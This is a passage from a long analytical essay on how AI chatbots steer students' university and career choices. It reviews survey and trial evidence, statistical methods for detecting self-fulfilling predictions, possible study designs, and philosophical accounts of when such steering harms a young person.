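Outside the United States, *How AI is influencing students' university decisions* (Seith, 2026) reported research in which AI had influenced nearly a quarter of international-school students' decisions about university. School leaders told Seith that pupils were increasingly anxious about "useless degrees" for jobs that AI might eliminate. Wonkhe, a higher-education website, described a survey of more than 4,000 British students and graduates in which one in ten had changed their career path because of AI,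 mainly for fear of automation. Almost a fifth used AI tools for careers advice, and most of those found them helpful. Some of these university and career decisions may have been responses to news about AI rather than to its advice, as when a student gives up graphic design after reading about automation.

### Trials with adults

Randomized trials give a better idea of how far people follow AI advice, but their participants have been adults. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial that assigned 2,302 people in Britain to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests.

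Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the control group, who had received suggestions about their hobbies. Many people evidently say yes to this question whatever the advice was about, so the chatbot was less persuasive than the first figure alone would suggest. Among people who discussed careers, 64.8 percent said they had followed the advice. In three weeks, that probably meant something like rewriting a CV more often than changing profession.

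Giving the chatbot personal information raised the share from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. People were about as likely to report following high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice, which is worrying if this also holds for pupils choosing courses. Younger adults were somewhat more likely than older ones to follow the advice, but that trend may not extend to 15-year-olds, whose parents and schools also influence their decisions. At the follow-up, people who had discussed a problem felt no better than those who had chatted about hobbies.

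People can prefer AI advice without being more influenced by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a real donation after talking with a chatbot, talking with another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donated about the same amount in all three groups. Human advice had no effect either, so people may have firm views about giving. A pupil who has no idea what to study could be easier to influence.

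A chatbot that knows more about its users does not always seem a better adviser. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied 992 adults who discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another's had the results of a long questionnaire, and a third's had no personal information. By the end, people in the first two groups were no more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than people in the third.

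Their comfort with human advisers changed more, falling among people whose chatbot had a memory or no personal information, but not in the questionnaire group. If the same happened to pupils, a chatbot could gradually replace the counselor or aunt who might have corrected it. The evidence is still thin. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the fall came from AI or from five days of thinking about difficult relationships.

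Adults' conversations about friendship differ greatly from a 14-year-old's choice of school subjects. The closest measured evidence about minors still comes from the Dutch careers platform, where job forecasts changed few pupils' favorite occupation. Pupils there could not discuss the forecasts with a chatbot.

### Options that families did not know about

The audits compare the advice that two pupils get from the same model. A pupil deciding whether to use a chatbot needs to compare its advice with whatever guidance she would have without it. Suppose a chatbot suggests universities ranked around 250th to a poor girl and around 115th to a rich girl with the same marks. The poor girl has been treated unfairly, but she may still be much better off than if she had applied only to the one college her parents knew.

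Many families have little other advice to turn to. The Learning Agency's *If AI Is Guiding Career Decisions, It Needs Better Data* describes American counselors with more than 500 pupils each. It cites a New York Times report in which families used chatbots to understand application forms, compare colleges and estimate the odds of admission. They found this more reassuring than working with counselors, partly because a chatbot is always available. Madeleine Rhyneer of EAB told Prothero that AI gives pupils without much access to a counselor information they might not otherwise have found. She also worried that a pupil with little adult support could skip college because of what a chatbot said.

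Some teachers want AI to help earlier than counselors usually can. In *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning* (2026), one described a school where pupils make a college and career plan in seventh grade and must choose two high school pathways by February of eighth grade. "High school is too late," she said, but she also felt that the school was pressing children to decide. Another teacher wanted AI to connect a pupil's interests with courses the school offers. A chatbot used that way could show a 13-year-old who likes video games that computing, art and physics are all relevant to that interest before she has to drop any of them.

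People often rate AI advice highly when they don't know where it came from. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked raters with experience as teachers, coaches or counselors to compare replies to 50 people who had written on Reddit about problems with self-discipline. The raters ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human replies, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on most measures, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better adviser. Nobody tracked what happened to the people who had asked for advice, so the rankings reflect only how helpful the replies seemed to the raters.

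Experience with simpler tools suggests that information can help when it is personal and easy to act on. Dai and Liu cite a 2025 study from Chile in which telling applicants their own chances of admission reduced application mistakes nationwide. They also cite an American experiment in which telling families about financial aid, without helping them with the form, had no effect. A chatbot can explain the form line by line at any hour, which many families could not get before. But in a third study they cite, showing students past admission outcomes backfired.

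People who discover an option through AI may be quite willing to pursue it. In the British trial, participants were more likely to report following advice that had surprised them. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not control how surprising the advice was. The finding is encouraging when AI introduces a pupil to marine engineering, but less so when it unexpectedly advises her to drop mathematics.

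### The step that nobody has measured

No study has yet measured whether following an AI adviser's recommendation changes a young person's later education, work or income. A third of pupils becoming keener on a college shows a change in preference, and rewriting a CV is a short-term action, but neither shows that a chatbot caused a pupil to learn less physics, finish a different degree or earn more at 30.

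Researchers have begun to study earlier parts of the question. *Can AI Guidance Improve University Programme Decisions?* is the plan for a trial that randomly assigns Danish applicants to either a chatbot or the ordinary national information website. The registry lists the trial as in development, with an end date of December 31, 2026. In *AI and Study Choice*, Hertweck (2026) describes a German trial that tests whether a chatbot's guidance and examples of institutions shift students' beliefs about their educational futures. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* covers about 4,000 jobseekers and includes employment among its outcomes. Because these people are already looking for work, the study will not show what happens when a pupil drops a course.

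A trial of human career guidance shows that the long-term effects of guidance can be measured. *The Long-Term Effects of Career Guidance in High School* (Renée, 2025) used official records to follow Canadian pupils up to age 29 after researchers had randomly invited some of them to a guidance program. The program raised the shares of pupils who enrolled in and graduated from four-year colleges. A similar study of 15-year-olds who start using an AI adviser today would not finish until 2040.

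## How the effect could be detected

The company behind an AI adviser can compare the adviser's predictions with exam results and admissions every year. This is the usual way to judge forecasting software, but it can't show whether the predictions helped to cause the results. Accuracy can even be high because low predictions discouraged students and led them to do worse.

### Why watching accuracy fails

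Medical researchers have worked out when an accurate prediction model harms patients by making its own predictions come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital uses a model to predict survival and treats only the patients who will probably live longest, those with slow-growing tumors. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumors. The patients who lose the treatment die sooner, as the model predicted, so the model separates long survivors from short ones even better than before.

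Suppose every pupil at a school takes advanced mathematics, and 80 of 100 pupils with high marks pass the final exam, compared with 50 of 100 with low marks. The school then buys software that predicts who will pass, and moves the low-mark group to a basic course, after which only 35 of them pass the same exam. A statistician tests the software by repeatedly picking one pupil who passed and one who failed, and checking whether the first had the higher forecast, with a tie counted as half right. The software's score rises from 66 percent before the move to 73 percent after it, even though 15 more pupils fail.

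If the school had instead kept everyone in the advanced course and tutored the low-mark group, perhaps 70 of that group would have passed. The ranking would then have been right only 57 percent of the time. A school that judged the software by its accuracy would keep it in the first case and drop it in the second.

Van Amsterdam's team proved its results for a simple setting. Before the model arrives, either everyone gets the treatment or nobody does. Afterwards, only one of two groups gets it, and the mix of people stays the same. This means that the treatment changes for only one group, and the ranking improves if that group's results move further from the other group's. Whether this is good or bad depends on who gets the treatment:

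| Before the model | With the model | If the ranking improves | If the ranking gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone got the treatment | Only those likely to do well get it | Harm | Benefit |
| Nobody got it | Only those likely to do well get it | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone got it | Only those likely to do badly get it | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody got it | Only those likely to do badly get it | Harm | Benefit |

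The first row describes the move to the basic course, and the last row describes the tutors. In simulations, harmful models could improve the ranking by more than 10 percentage points without unusually strong treatment effects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking a model already introduced without a proper trial. Few schools fit the table exactly, because most were sorting pupils in some way before they had software.

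Checking calibration gives a better warning in this setting. The software gave pupils with low marks a 50 percent chance of passing, but only 35 percent passed after the move, so its forecasts no longer match the results. The researchers proved that if a model was calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated once people act on its predictions, then for each group, either the treatment stayed the same or the new treatment worked, on average, as well as the old one. A company therefore can't use lasting calibration as evidence that its predictions lead to better decisions.

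The company can easily erase this warning by accident if it retrains the software on the new results. The forecast for low-mark pupils will then become 35 percent, and the software will be calibrated again. Perdomo points out that an observer who sees only results from after the launch may conclude that the forecaster is very good and has no influence. The same problem arose with the two invented advisers, whose forecasts of 40 and 70 percent both came true.

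Results from before the launch help, but calibration can also fail because the exam got harder or a good teacher left. Fybish and Susnjak describe a method for distinguishing a model's influence from outside changes, but it requires deliberately giving some people wrong predictions. Any of these checks would also be hard to apply to a chatbot that suggests six colleges without stating any chances.

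### The difference a prediction makes

To find out whether a prediction affects pupils, a researcher has to estimate how the same pupil would do after a favorable prediction and after an unfavorable one. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, write the expected result as

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)].

For an outcome Y that is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, this is the probability that Kim and Perdomo write as p\*(x, ŷ), with x again standing for what the adviser knows about the pupil. The term do(Ŷ = ŷ) means that somebody sets the prediction to ŷ, whatever the software would otherwise have predicted. E stands for the average over pupils of this kind. The effect is then

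M(x, favorable) − M(x, unfavorable).

If 50 percent of a group of pupils would pass after a favorable prediction and 40 percent after an unfavorable one, the difference is +10 percentage points. A positive difference means the prediction is self-fulfilling, and a negative one means it is self-defeating.

The difference alone doesn't show whether the favorable prediction helped or the unfavorable one hurt. To find out, the researcher also needs a group of pupils who get no prediction. If 48 percent of them pass, then 8 of the 10 points come from the unfavorable prediction and 2 from the favorable one.

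Ordinary records are seldom enough to tell whether a prediction changed a pupil's results, because software usually gives the same prediction to pupils with the same record. If every pupil with a C in mathematics gets an unfavorable prediction, there are no pupils with a C and a favorable prediction to compare them with. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that without further assumptions, even unlimited records of this kind can't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the C.

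Records can be enough to detect the effect in three situations: when chance affects the prediction, when the prediction changes suddenly at a cut-off, and when the software's formula is more complicated than the real link between marks and results. As an example of the third, if each extra mark raised a pupil's chance of success by the same amount, a graph of results against marks would be a straight line. If the software's forecasts follow a curve instead, and the results curve in the same way, the forecasts must have caused the curve in the results. This works only if the line really would have been straight without the forecasts, which is hard to know about pupils.

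Chatbots may already provide some of the randomness needed to detect the effect. They choose their words partly at random, so pupils who type the same question can get different lists of colleges, and a company could compare what they did next. But pupils rarely type exactly the same question, and one who dislikes an answer can ask again until a better one appears.

### A test with random predictions

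The most direct way to detect the effect is to assign predictions at random. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) describes a test of this kind that a company could run before building a model. The researcher tosses a coin to decide whether each person receives a favorable or unfavorable prediction, waits for the outcomes, and counts the successes in each group. A chi-squared test then shows whether the success rates differ by more than chance would usually produce.

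They also worked out how many people the test needs. If a is the success rate after a favorable prediction and b is the rate after an unfavorable one, the minimum number in each group is

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

If predictions have no effect, the test statistic exceeds 3.841 only 5 percent of the time. For success rates of 90 and 80 percent, a + b is 1.7, so the numerator is 3.4 − 2.89 = 0.51 and the denominator is 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. Dividing gives 25.5, and multiplying by 3.841 gives about 98 pupils in each group.

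This minimum is too small for a real study. With 98 pupils per group, the test statistic is expected to land right at the threshold, so luck will put it below the threshold about half the time and the researcher will miss a real effect. To detect the effect 80 percent of the time, which is a common target, a study needs roughly twice as many pupils:

| Success after favorable prediction | Success after unfavorable prediction | Minimum per group | Per group for 80% detection |
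|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 98 | 200 |
| 90% | 88% | 1,880 | 3,840 |
| 50% | 40% | 190 | 390 |
| 50% | 48% | 4,800 | 9,800 |

Small effects take large samples to detect, because halving the difference between groups quadruples the number of people needed. By the same formula, the New York trial of emailed school recommendations would have needed about 620 pupils per group for a 50% chance of confirming the difference it found in placements, but only 444 pupils' parents got the emails.

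Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the number of people available. For example, if about half of pupils succeed, a study with 1,000 pupils in each group will miss an effect of less than 4 percentage points more than half the time. Even if such a study found no effect, the advice could still harm tens of thousands of pupils out of a million.

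In simulations, the random test was more reliable than an older method that monitors a running model for changes in how many true cases it identifies. The random test also needed only about a tenth as many records. The older method did worst when the model was accurate, because only wrong predictions affected anybody in the simulations. The comparison may be a little unfair to the older method, since the researchers had to rebuild it from a written description.

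The researchers knew of no real dataset made for studying such effects, so they tried the test on data from a Japanese fashion website that had shuffled the positions of recommended clothes. Position affected clicks on men's clothes but not detectably on women's. The effect on men's clothes was so small that the test detected it in only about half of the samples of 100,000. A position on a page is only loosely like a prediction. A click also takes seconds, whereas a degree takes years, and the researchers list such delays as a limitation of their method.

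The test also compares only averages. If an unfavorable prediction lowers the pass rate of anxious pupils by 10 points and raises that of an equal number of stubborn pupils by 10 points, the two groups being compared will have the same overall pass rate. A significant difference therefore shows that predictions affect pupils' results, but they may do so even when the test finds no such difference. A researcher can test anxious and stubborn pupils separately, preferably with the subgroups chosen in advance, but each subgroup then has to be large enough for its own test.

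### Studies that don't mislead pupils

It is hard to justify randomly assigning a 15-year-old to be told that she will probably fail physics. If the prediction is self-fulfilling, the study harms her. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the predictions unchanged and randomizing something else.

Schools could detect the effect by withholding the tool from some pupils. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose this for medical risk scores, and their reason applies to schools too. Suppose that software marks pupils who are often absent as likely to fail, and the school gives them tutors, so most of them pass. When the company retrains the software on these results, the new version treats absence as fairly harmless. The school then stops the tutoring, and the absent pupils fail. A randomly chosen group without scores would show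 how absence affects pupils when nobody acts on the software's predictions.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it is often unethical not to have a group that goes without the score, because the harm to its members is limited, while without such a group everybody gets a misleading score. The group must be only as big as is needed to train the next version well. Under their assumptions, if the population grows a thousandfold, the total harm grows only a hundredfold. They also assume that the score is useful. Nobody knows whether AI course advice is useful to pupils, so those who go without it may be better off.

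Comparing pupils who have a tool with pupils who don't measures the tool's overall effect, but not the effect of an unfavorable prediction. To measure that, the software can calculate a prediction for every pupil and show it to a random half, as in the invented physics trial described earlier. The researcher can then compare pupils who saw a low prediction with pupils whose low prediction was withheld, without giving anyone a deliberately false one.

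Pupils who don't use AI are getting harder to find. Suppose a new AI adviser persuades an extra 10 percent of pupils to apply to a four-year college. If 46 percent of the comparison group, the share of AI users in EAB's survey, use another chatbot with the same effect, researchers will measure a difference of only 5.4 points and will need more than three times as many pupils to detect it. Researchers who can't keep pupils from using other chatbots can at least ask them which ones they used.

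Another option is to give everybody advice but vary how the adviser presents it. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of an AI-Based Guidance Tool for Post-Secondary Planning* (De Witte and Polanco-Jimenez, 2025), a registered trial, randomly assigns secondary pupils with migrant backgrounds to one of four chatbot personas, including a neutral one that only answers factual questions and a friendly, enthusiastic guide. An adviser could similarly tell one group that 4 in 10 pupils with marks like theirs passed physics and tell another that 6 in 10 did not. Both statements give the same fact, so if fewer pupils in the second group choose physics, the wording caused the difference. But this design can't show whether either group did better than it would have without advice.

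When the adviser rates two careers about equally suitable for a pupil, such as nursing and radiography, it could also choose at random which to list first. This would hardly disadvantage the pupil, and the results from thousands of pupils would show how much being listed first matters. Small random changes to a prediction work in the same way, but according to Mendler-Dünner's team, they reveal only the effects of similarly small changes.

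Some tools already treat similar pupils differently because they fall on either side of a cutoff. If a planner labels a college "safe" when the estimated chance of admission is at least 80 percent, a researcher can compare pupils at 79 and 81 percent, as the Wisconsin study did for red and yellow labels. This method doesn't require changing the advice, but the researcher needs the exact scores, and an adviser that answers in paragraphs may have no such cutoff.

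### Waiting lists and whole schools

A company that can't serve every school at once could choose at random which schools get the tool first. This staggered rollout is easier to defend than withholding the tool permanently. It is also better than comparing a school's results before and after the launch, because van Amsterdam's team warns that general trends or other new policies may change those results.

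If the tool advises on a choice that pupils make only once, a comparison group can remain even after every school has the tool. Suppose half the schools get it in August 2027 and the rest a year later. Pupils at the later schools who apply to college in the fall of 2027 will finish their applications without it, so researchers can compare them with applicants from the earlier schools at any later age. A tool that pupils use from age 13 to 18 would require a much longer wait between the two groups of schools.

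Assigning whole schools also helps when pupils affect one another. If a chatbot tells one girl that she has a good chance of getting into a college, she may tell her friends, including some in the comparison group. If they then apply too, the difference between the groups will shrink. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a similar design in medicine, in which researchers randomly give some doctors access to a model and compare their patients' average outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients.

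This requires more pupils, because those at the same school tend to resemble one another. With m pupils in each school, the number needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between schools. For 100 pupils per school and a ρ of 5 percent, the factor is 5.95, so the 390 pupils per group in the earlier table become about 2,300, or 23 schools. Studies of this size are possible. *Brief yet Effective* (Barrios-Fernández, Eluchans-Errázuriz and Ramírez-Espinoza, 2026) reports a randomized trial of group counseling in Chile with 26,853 final-year pupils from 229 high schools.

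Even whole schools affect one another when their pupils compete for the same places. In *Perceived Ability and School Choices*, Bobba, Frisancho and Pariguana gave feedback about academic performance to a random subset of high school applicants in Mexico City. The feedback helped place applicants in schools that better fitted their skills, and more of them graduated on time. But they estimated with a model that if every applicant got feedback, congestion would make later outcomes less equal. So a trial showing that advice works for a few hundred pupils can be a poor guide to what happens when everyone gets it. For China's application planners, the best comparison would be between whole provinces, but there are only about 30 of them.

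### Early markers

The most important outcomes appear late in any study, but researchers can look at earlier ones, such as which courses pupils choose, where they apply and which colleges they remove from their lists. With a comparison group, researchers could estimate how many of the pupils who removed a college from their list after using AI would have done so anyway.

Some of these markers almost guarantee the later outcome. A pupil who doesn't apply to a college can't attend it, and one who lacks a required subject can't enter the degree. Applying or taking the subject makes the outcome much less certain, since many pupils who apply don't get in, and many who take physics never become engineers.

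An early marker can stand in for a later outcome if the advice affects the outcome only through the marker, and if the marker raises the chance of the outcome as much for the pupils the advice persuaded as it did for earlier pupils. Suppose advice persuades 10 more pupils in every 100 to take physics, and past physics pupils were 30 points more likely to finish an engineering degree than similar pupils who didn't take it. That suggests 3 more engineers per 100 pupils. But past pupils chose physics because they liked it. If physics raises the newly persuaded pupils' chances by only 10 points, there will be just one more engineer. The estimate would also be wrong if the advice discouraged some pupils so much that they stopped working in their other subjects.

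Early markers can mislead. *Scaling student support with conversational artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a four-year randomized trial of a text-messaging chatbot at a large public university. The chatbot helped students complete administrative tasks on time but had no detectable effect on their academic performance or on whether they stayed enrolled, so task completion alone would have been a poor guide to those later outcomes. Changes in belief can mislead too, because the job forecasts on the Dutch careers platform changed what pupils believed much more than what they chose.

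The best way to check a marker is to find an older trial that recorded both the marker and the later outcome, and see whether the marker would have predicted the effect on the outcome. Few such trials of advice exist, but long ones can find real effects. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a six-year trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising program raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points.

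### Linked records and privacy

Researchers usually have to link pupils in a study to education and tax records to learn about their degrees and earnings. This is much cheaper than finding thousands of former pupils and asking them, and people can't misremember or exaggerate their results. But some links fail, as they did for many pupils in the Dutch experiment. If discouraged pupils are harder to find in the records than encouraged ones, the comparison will be biased.

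Linking records also carries a privacy risk, which is unusually high for chatbots because a pupil who asks about careers may mention her depression or her father's debts, and the study has to be able to identify her for ten years or more. Measuring long-term effects doesn't require most of the text, so the company could send a statistics office only the pupil's assigned group, the predictions and the recommendations. The office could replace her name with a code before researchers see anything, and ask her for consent again when she turns 18. These steps would make a leak less harmful, but a rare combination of school, subjects and career could still identify her.

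### What to record from the first day

*Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, and Mendler-Dünner's team both stress that the predictions themselves must be in the records. Companies often keep only the facts about a person and the eventual outcome, and nobody can reconstruct the predictions later if the model has changed. For an AI adviser, a useful record would include:

- what the adviser knew about the pupil at the time, including facts saved from earlier chats
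- the prediction, with its exact score if there was one, even if the pupil never saw it
- the recommendations in the order shown, and the words around them
- the version of the model and its instructions
- anything that chance decided, and the probability of each alternative
- whether the pupil read the advice, and what the pupil and any adult did next
- the date and source of each later outcome

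The company also needs some of these facts about pupils who didn't get the advice, or there will be nobody to compare.

The model version matters because predictions based on old records can be wrong once the adviser's forecasts change. Suppose a pupil's final mark rises by 0.2 points for every point by which the adviser raises its forecast, and a new version gives forecasts that are 10 points higher. Marks will then rise by 2 points, though nothing in the pupils' own records explains the increase. In the simple model that Mendler-Dünner's team analyzed, ignoring this effect adds a squared error of 0.2² × 10² = 4. The added error grows with the square of the forecast's influence and the square of the change in forecasts.

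When a study finds no effect, a record of what people did after receiving the advice helps explain why. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen caseworkers access to a tool that suggested programs for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so the study is weak evidence about whether the suggestions were good. A study of a chatbot could have the same problem if pupils used it once and then forgot about it.

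A chatbot's predictions are harder to record than a risk score because the chatbot often doesn't state them. The company running it could have it record its estimate for each recommended college separately, where the pupil can't see it. But that estimate may not be what produced the recommendation, so researchers should also keep the list of recommended colleges.

### A possible study of a college-advice chatbot

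The closest existing plan is *AI Recommendations for Centralized University Applications* (2026), a study in the AEA RCT Registry led by a researcher at Yale. It uses a web platform to give recommendations to high school students in Greece. The registry lists it as running from April 20 to May 1, 2026, which is long enough to study students' plans but not what happens to them at university.

A longer study could begin with 160 American high schools, each with 100 final-year pupils who plan to apply to college. In August, chance gives the chatbot to 80 schools, while the other 80 wait a year. Every pupil in all 160 schools first names a favorite college, and the software estimates the pupil's chance of getting in. In the schools with the chatbot, chance then decides which half of the pupils see their estimate. Everybody there gets the same help with deadlines and forms, and pupils in all the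 schools can still see their counselor. This allows three comparisons:

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Estimate shown or hidden, within chatbot schools | The effect of seeing the estimate |
| Pupils with hidden estimates and pupils in waiting schools | The effect of the chatbot's other help, and of what friends pass on |
| All pupils in chatbot schools and in waiting schools | The effect of introducing the chatbot |

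The first comparison has 4,000 pupils in each group. If about half of pupils do what the researchers are measuring, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of just over 3 percentage points. The third has 8,000 in each group, but the smallest difference it could detect is about 5 points, because whole schools are assigned at random rather than individual pupils.

Pupils with a low estimate are the most informative. Suppose the first comparison has 1,000 of them on each side. If 60 percent apply to their favorite college when the estimate is hidden and 50 percent do when they see it, the study would almost certainly detect the fall. A fall in admissions would be harder to detect. If 12 percent get in when the estimate is hidden and 10.5 percent do when they see it, the study would need about 3,400 pupils on each side for an even chance of confirming the difference. The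 researchers would have to rely partly on applications as an early marker, which is reasonable because nobody gets in without applying.

Losing those 15 admissions wouldn't prove that the pupils were worse off, since some may have spent the time on an application that suited them better. The study should therefore also record where every pupil enrolls, what it costs and whether they finish.

If the study began in August 2027, application lists would be complete within about six months, enrollment records by fall 2028, and records of four-year degrees in 2032 at the earliest. The researchers should ask at the start for permission to link records, because finding 16,000 former pupils five years later would be much harder.

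## When steering a young person is a harm

Suppose the proposed study of a college-advice chatbot finds that pupils who see a low estimate are less likely to apply to their favorite college. The researchers would have found an effect, but to call it a harm they would need an account of what the pupils lost or how the adviser mistreated them. At least four such accounts exist, and they disagree about some ordinary cases.

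### A worse path

On the simplest account, which is based on welfare, advice harms a pupil if it leads her to take a path that is worse for her than the one she would otherwise have taken. To apply this account, we need to know roughly how the other path would have gone and have a standard for comparing the two.

The welfare account can often support the claim that a tool harms pupils, but seldom the claim that it harmed a particular pupil, because nobody can observe how that pupil would have done without the advice. If 600 of 1,000 pupils finish a degree without the advice, and 570 of 1,000 similar pupils finish one with it, the advice probably reduced the number of graduates by about 30. Nobody can identify which pupils lost out.

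Finding a standard for harm is harder, because the path a pupil takes shapes his own preferences, which are the obvious standard. A boy whose adviser steers him into accountancy at 15 may enjoy orderly work at 30, have most of his friends at the firm, and be glad he never studied music. If he had become a musician, he might be just as glad to have avoided accountancy.

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, explains why this kind of gladness proves little. In one example, a person who likes challenging authority considers joining the Army Reserves, which would make her more respectful of authority and lead her to value the change. Harman thinks her future approval is a bad reason to join. Being glad afterwards is often a sign that a choice was the best one, but people can also be glad because they are attached to who they have become or to someone they love. A woman who had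 a child at 14 can reasonably be glad she did, because she loves that child, and still accept that waiting would have been better. In the same way, the accountant's contentment can be reasonable without showing that the advice was good.

Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, asks when adults who decide for a child may rely on the child being glad later. She describes an old circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The father could have predicted his son's gratitude, but he considered only that future. The boy would also have been glad if his father had left his legs alone, and that gladness would have been more trustworthy. People sometimes stop wanting what they can no longer have, without noticing the change. The philosopher Jon Elster called the resulting preferences adaptive, and the clown's gratitude may reflect one.

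Howard therefore compares the child's likely attitudes on every path. A decision passes her test if the child would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. Piano lessons might pass. If the child would reasonably be glad either way, as the accountant might be, the test doesn't settle the choice and the adult needs other reasons. For career advice, this suggests giving more weight to outcomes such as debt, health and unemployment, which people on any path have reason to care about. The pupil's contentment still counts, but it counts less when the advice led them to give up the alternatives early.

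### The open future

In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future." Children can't yet exercise an adult's right to choose their own work, religion and family, but other people can violate that right in advance. Feinberg compared this to cutting off the legs of an infant too young to walk, which would violate the infant's future right to walk down the street. He concluded that adults hold such rights in trust for the child and must keep those choices available until the child can make them.

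On this account, talking a 14-year-old out of physics can be wrong even if she never misses it, because it settles a choice that belonged to the adult she will become. Ebels-Duggan explains in *Featured Philosop-her* that, for Feinberg, an Amish child who grows up to live willingly by Amish values had an open future only if the child also had access to a range of options.

Every education closes options, since a child who practices the violin for two hours a day can't spend those hours on gymnastics. Feinberg sometimes wrote that a child should reach adulthood with as many options as possible. Millum (2014), in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, argues that providing this would use up everything parents or the state have, and that even a duty not to close options would be too strict. He imagines a mother who moves to another city for a good job. Her son's new school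 is adequate, but it has no music lessons and teaches one fewer foreign language. She has made some futures harder for him to reach, yet it is implausible that she has violated his rights.

Millum also objects that respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If a man agrees today to lend his pen, it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow. A young child has no autonomous decision to respect yet, so the rights of the future adult don't determine what others may do in the meantime. Millum finds the comparison with the infant's legs misleading too, because the infant already has a right not to be maimed and would lose a basic capacity rather than a few of its uses.

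A right to some reasonable range of options is more plausible, but it doesn't specify which options a child must have. In *No right to an open future* (2025), Millum concludes that there is no distinctive right of this kind, and that the justified claims people attribute to it rest on the child's interests or on other rights.

If he is correct, closing options still matters, but as part of welfare. Neither a 14-year-old nor her adviser knows much about what she will want at 25, so keeping physics protects her in case she needs it later. Suppose one in ten pupils who would drop it at 14 will later want a degree that requires it. Keeping all ten in physics helps that one pupil but takes several hours a week from the other nine. This may be worthwhile for physics, which many degrees require, but not for a subject that few require.

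### Different advice for similar pupils

On the fairness account, an adviser also does wrong if two pupils have the same ability and aims, and it directs one of them towards a worse option because of that pupil's group. We can check this by comparing the advice each pupil received, without waiting 15 years. One example is the audit in which chatbots suggested lower-ranked universities to poorer students.

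It can be hard to decide which differences between pupils are relevant. Money matters to a poor pupil, for example, but an adviser can give him the same list as his rich classmate, add the costs and scholarships, and leave the decision to him.

Ability is a harder problem. *Beyond "Fairness"* (Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues, 2021) says that researchers have tested for decades whether exams such as the SAT predict equally well for different groups, but have paid less attention to how the exams define ability or whom they may harm even when they work as intended. If one of two pupils with equal marks went to a much worse school, she may well be more able, and equal advice would then prolong the effects of her worse schooling. Fairness alone is also not enough, because a company could achieve it by giving the rich pupil a worse list.

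### Mistakes that nobody notices

King and Mertens think most critics of self-fulfilling predictions focus on the bad results and overlook what is distinctive about the predictions themselves. When an ordinary prediction is wrong, the result contradicts it and somebody looks for the fault, but a self-fulfilling prediction comes true, so the result doesn't alert anyone to its mistakes.

They illustrate this with police software that has a bug that makes its forecasts of where crime will occur random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted places. The officers record more crime there, so the forecasts seem right. Another captain changes which officers patrol those places but not how many. She finds no unusual amount of crime and begins to ask questions. The first captain will probably trust the software more each month. If the programmers add the first captain's crime figures to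 their data, the next forecasts will repeat the error.

Holding anyone responsible is also difficult. The programmers can reply that they only made forecasts, and the captain can reply that she only relied on them. A software company and a school counselor could give the same answers about a girl who dropped physics.

This complaint is about how people manage predictions and doesn't identify an injury to any pupil. A hidden mistake can even help a pupil, as when a teacher wrongly thinks a girl is gifted and she flourishes under the attention. The complaint is therefore more useful for explaining why other harms can continue for years than as a separate account of harm. King and Mertens themselves accept that a control group could reveal the problem.

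### Three pupils

The accounts are easier to judge on particular cases, and the three pupils here are invented.

Lena wants to study medicine at a university that admits on exam scores, and hers will be far too low. An adviser tells her she won't get in, so she doesn't apply. No advice would have got her in, so the adviser closed no option that was open to her. The advice was also fair if the adviser would have said the same to a richer pupil with her scores.

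The forecast could still harm Lena in other ways. Morton and Paul observe in *Grit* that people often quit because they lose confidence that more effort will bring success. Lena might take a statement about one university as a judgment of her overall ability and stop working at chemistry. The forecast would also have come true whatever the adviser said, but something other than advice might have changed the result. If a year of tutoring would have raised her score enough, an adviser that gave only the forecast failed to help her, although it didn't make her worse off.

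An adviser tells Omar that he would do well in an expensive private degree. He borrows to pay for it, drops out after two years and owes $40,000. He had planned to take a cheaper local course, which he would have finished, so the advice left him worse off. It may still have been good advice when he got it. Suppose that 60 of 100 pupils like Omar finish the expensive degree and end up $200,000 better off, while 40 drop out and lose $40,000 each. The average gain is $104,000. If the same 100 pupils took the local course, 75 would gain $120,000 each and 25 would lose $10,000 each, for an average gain of $87,500.

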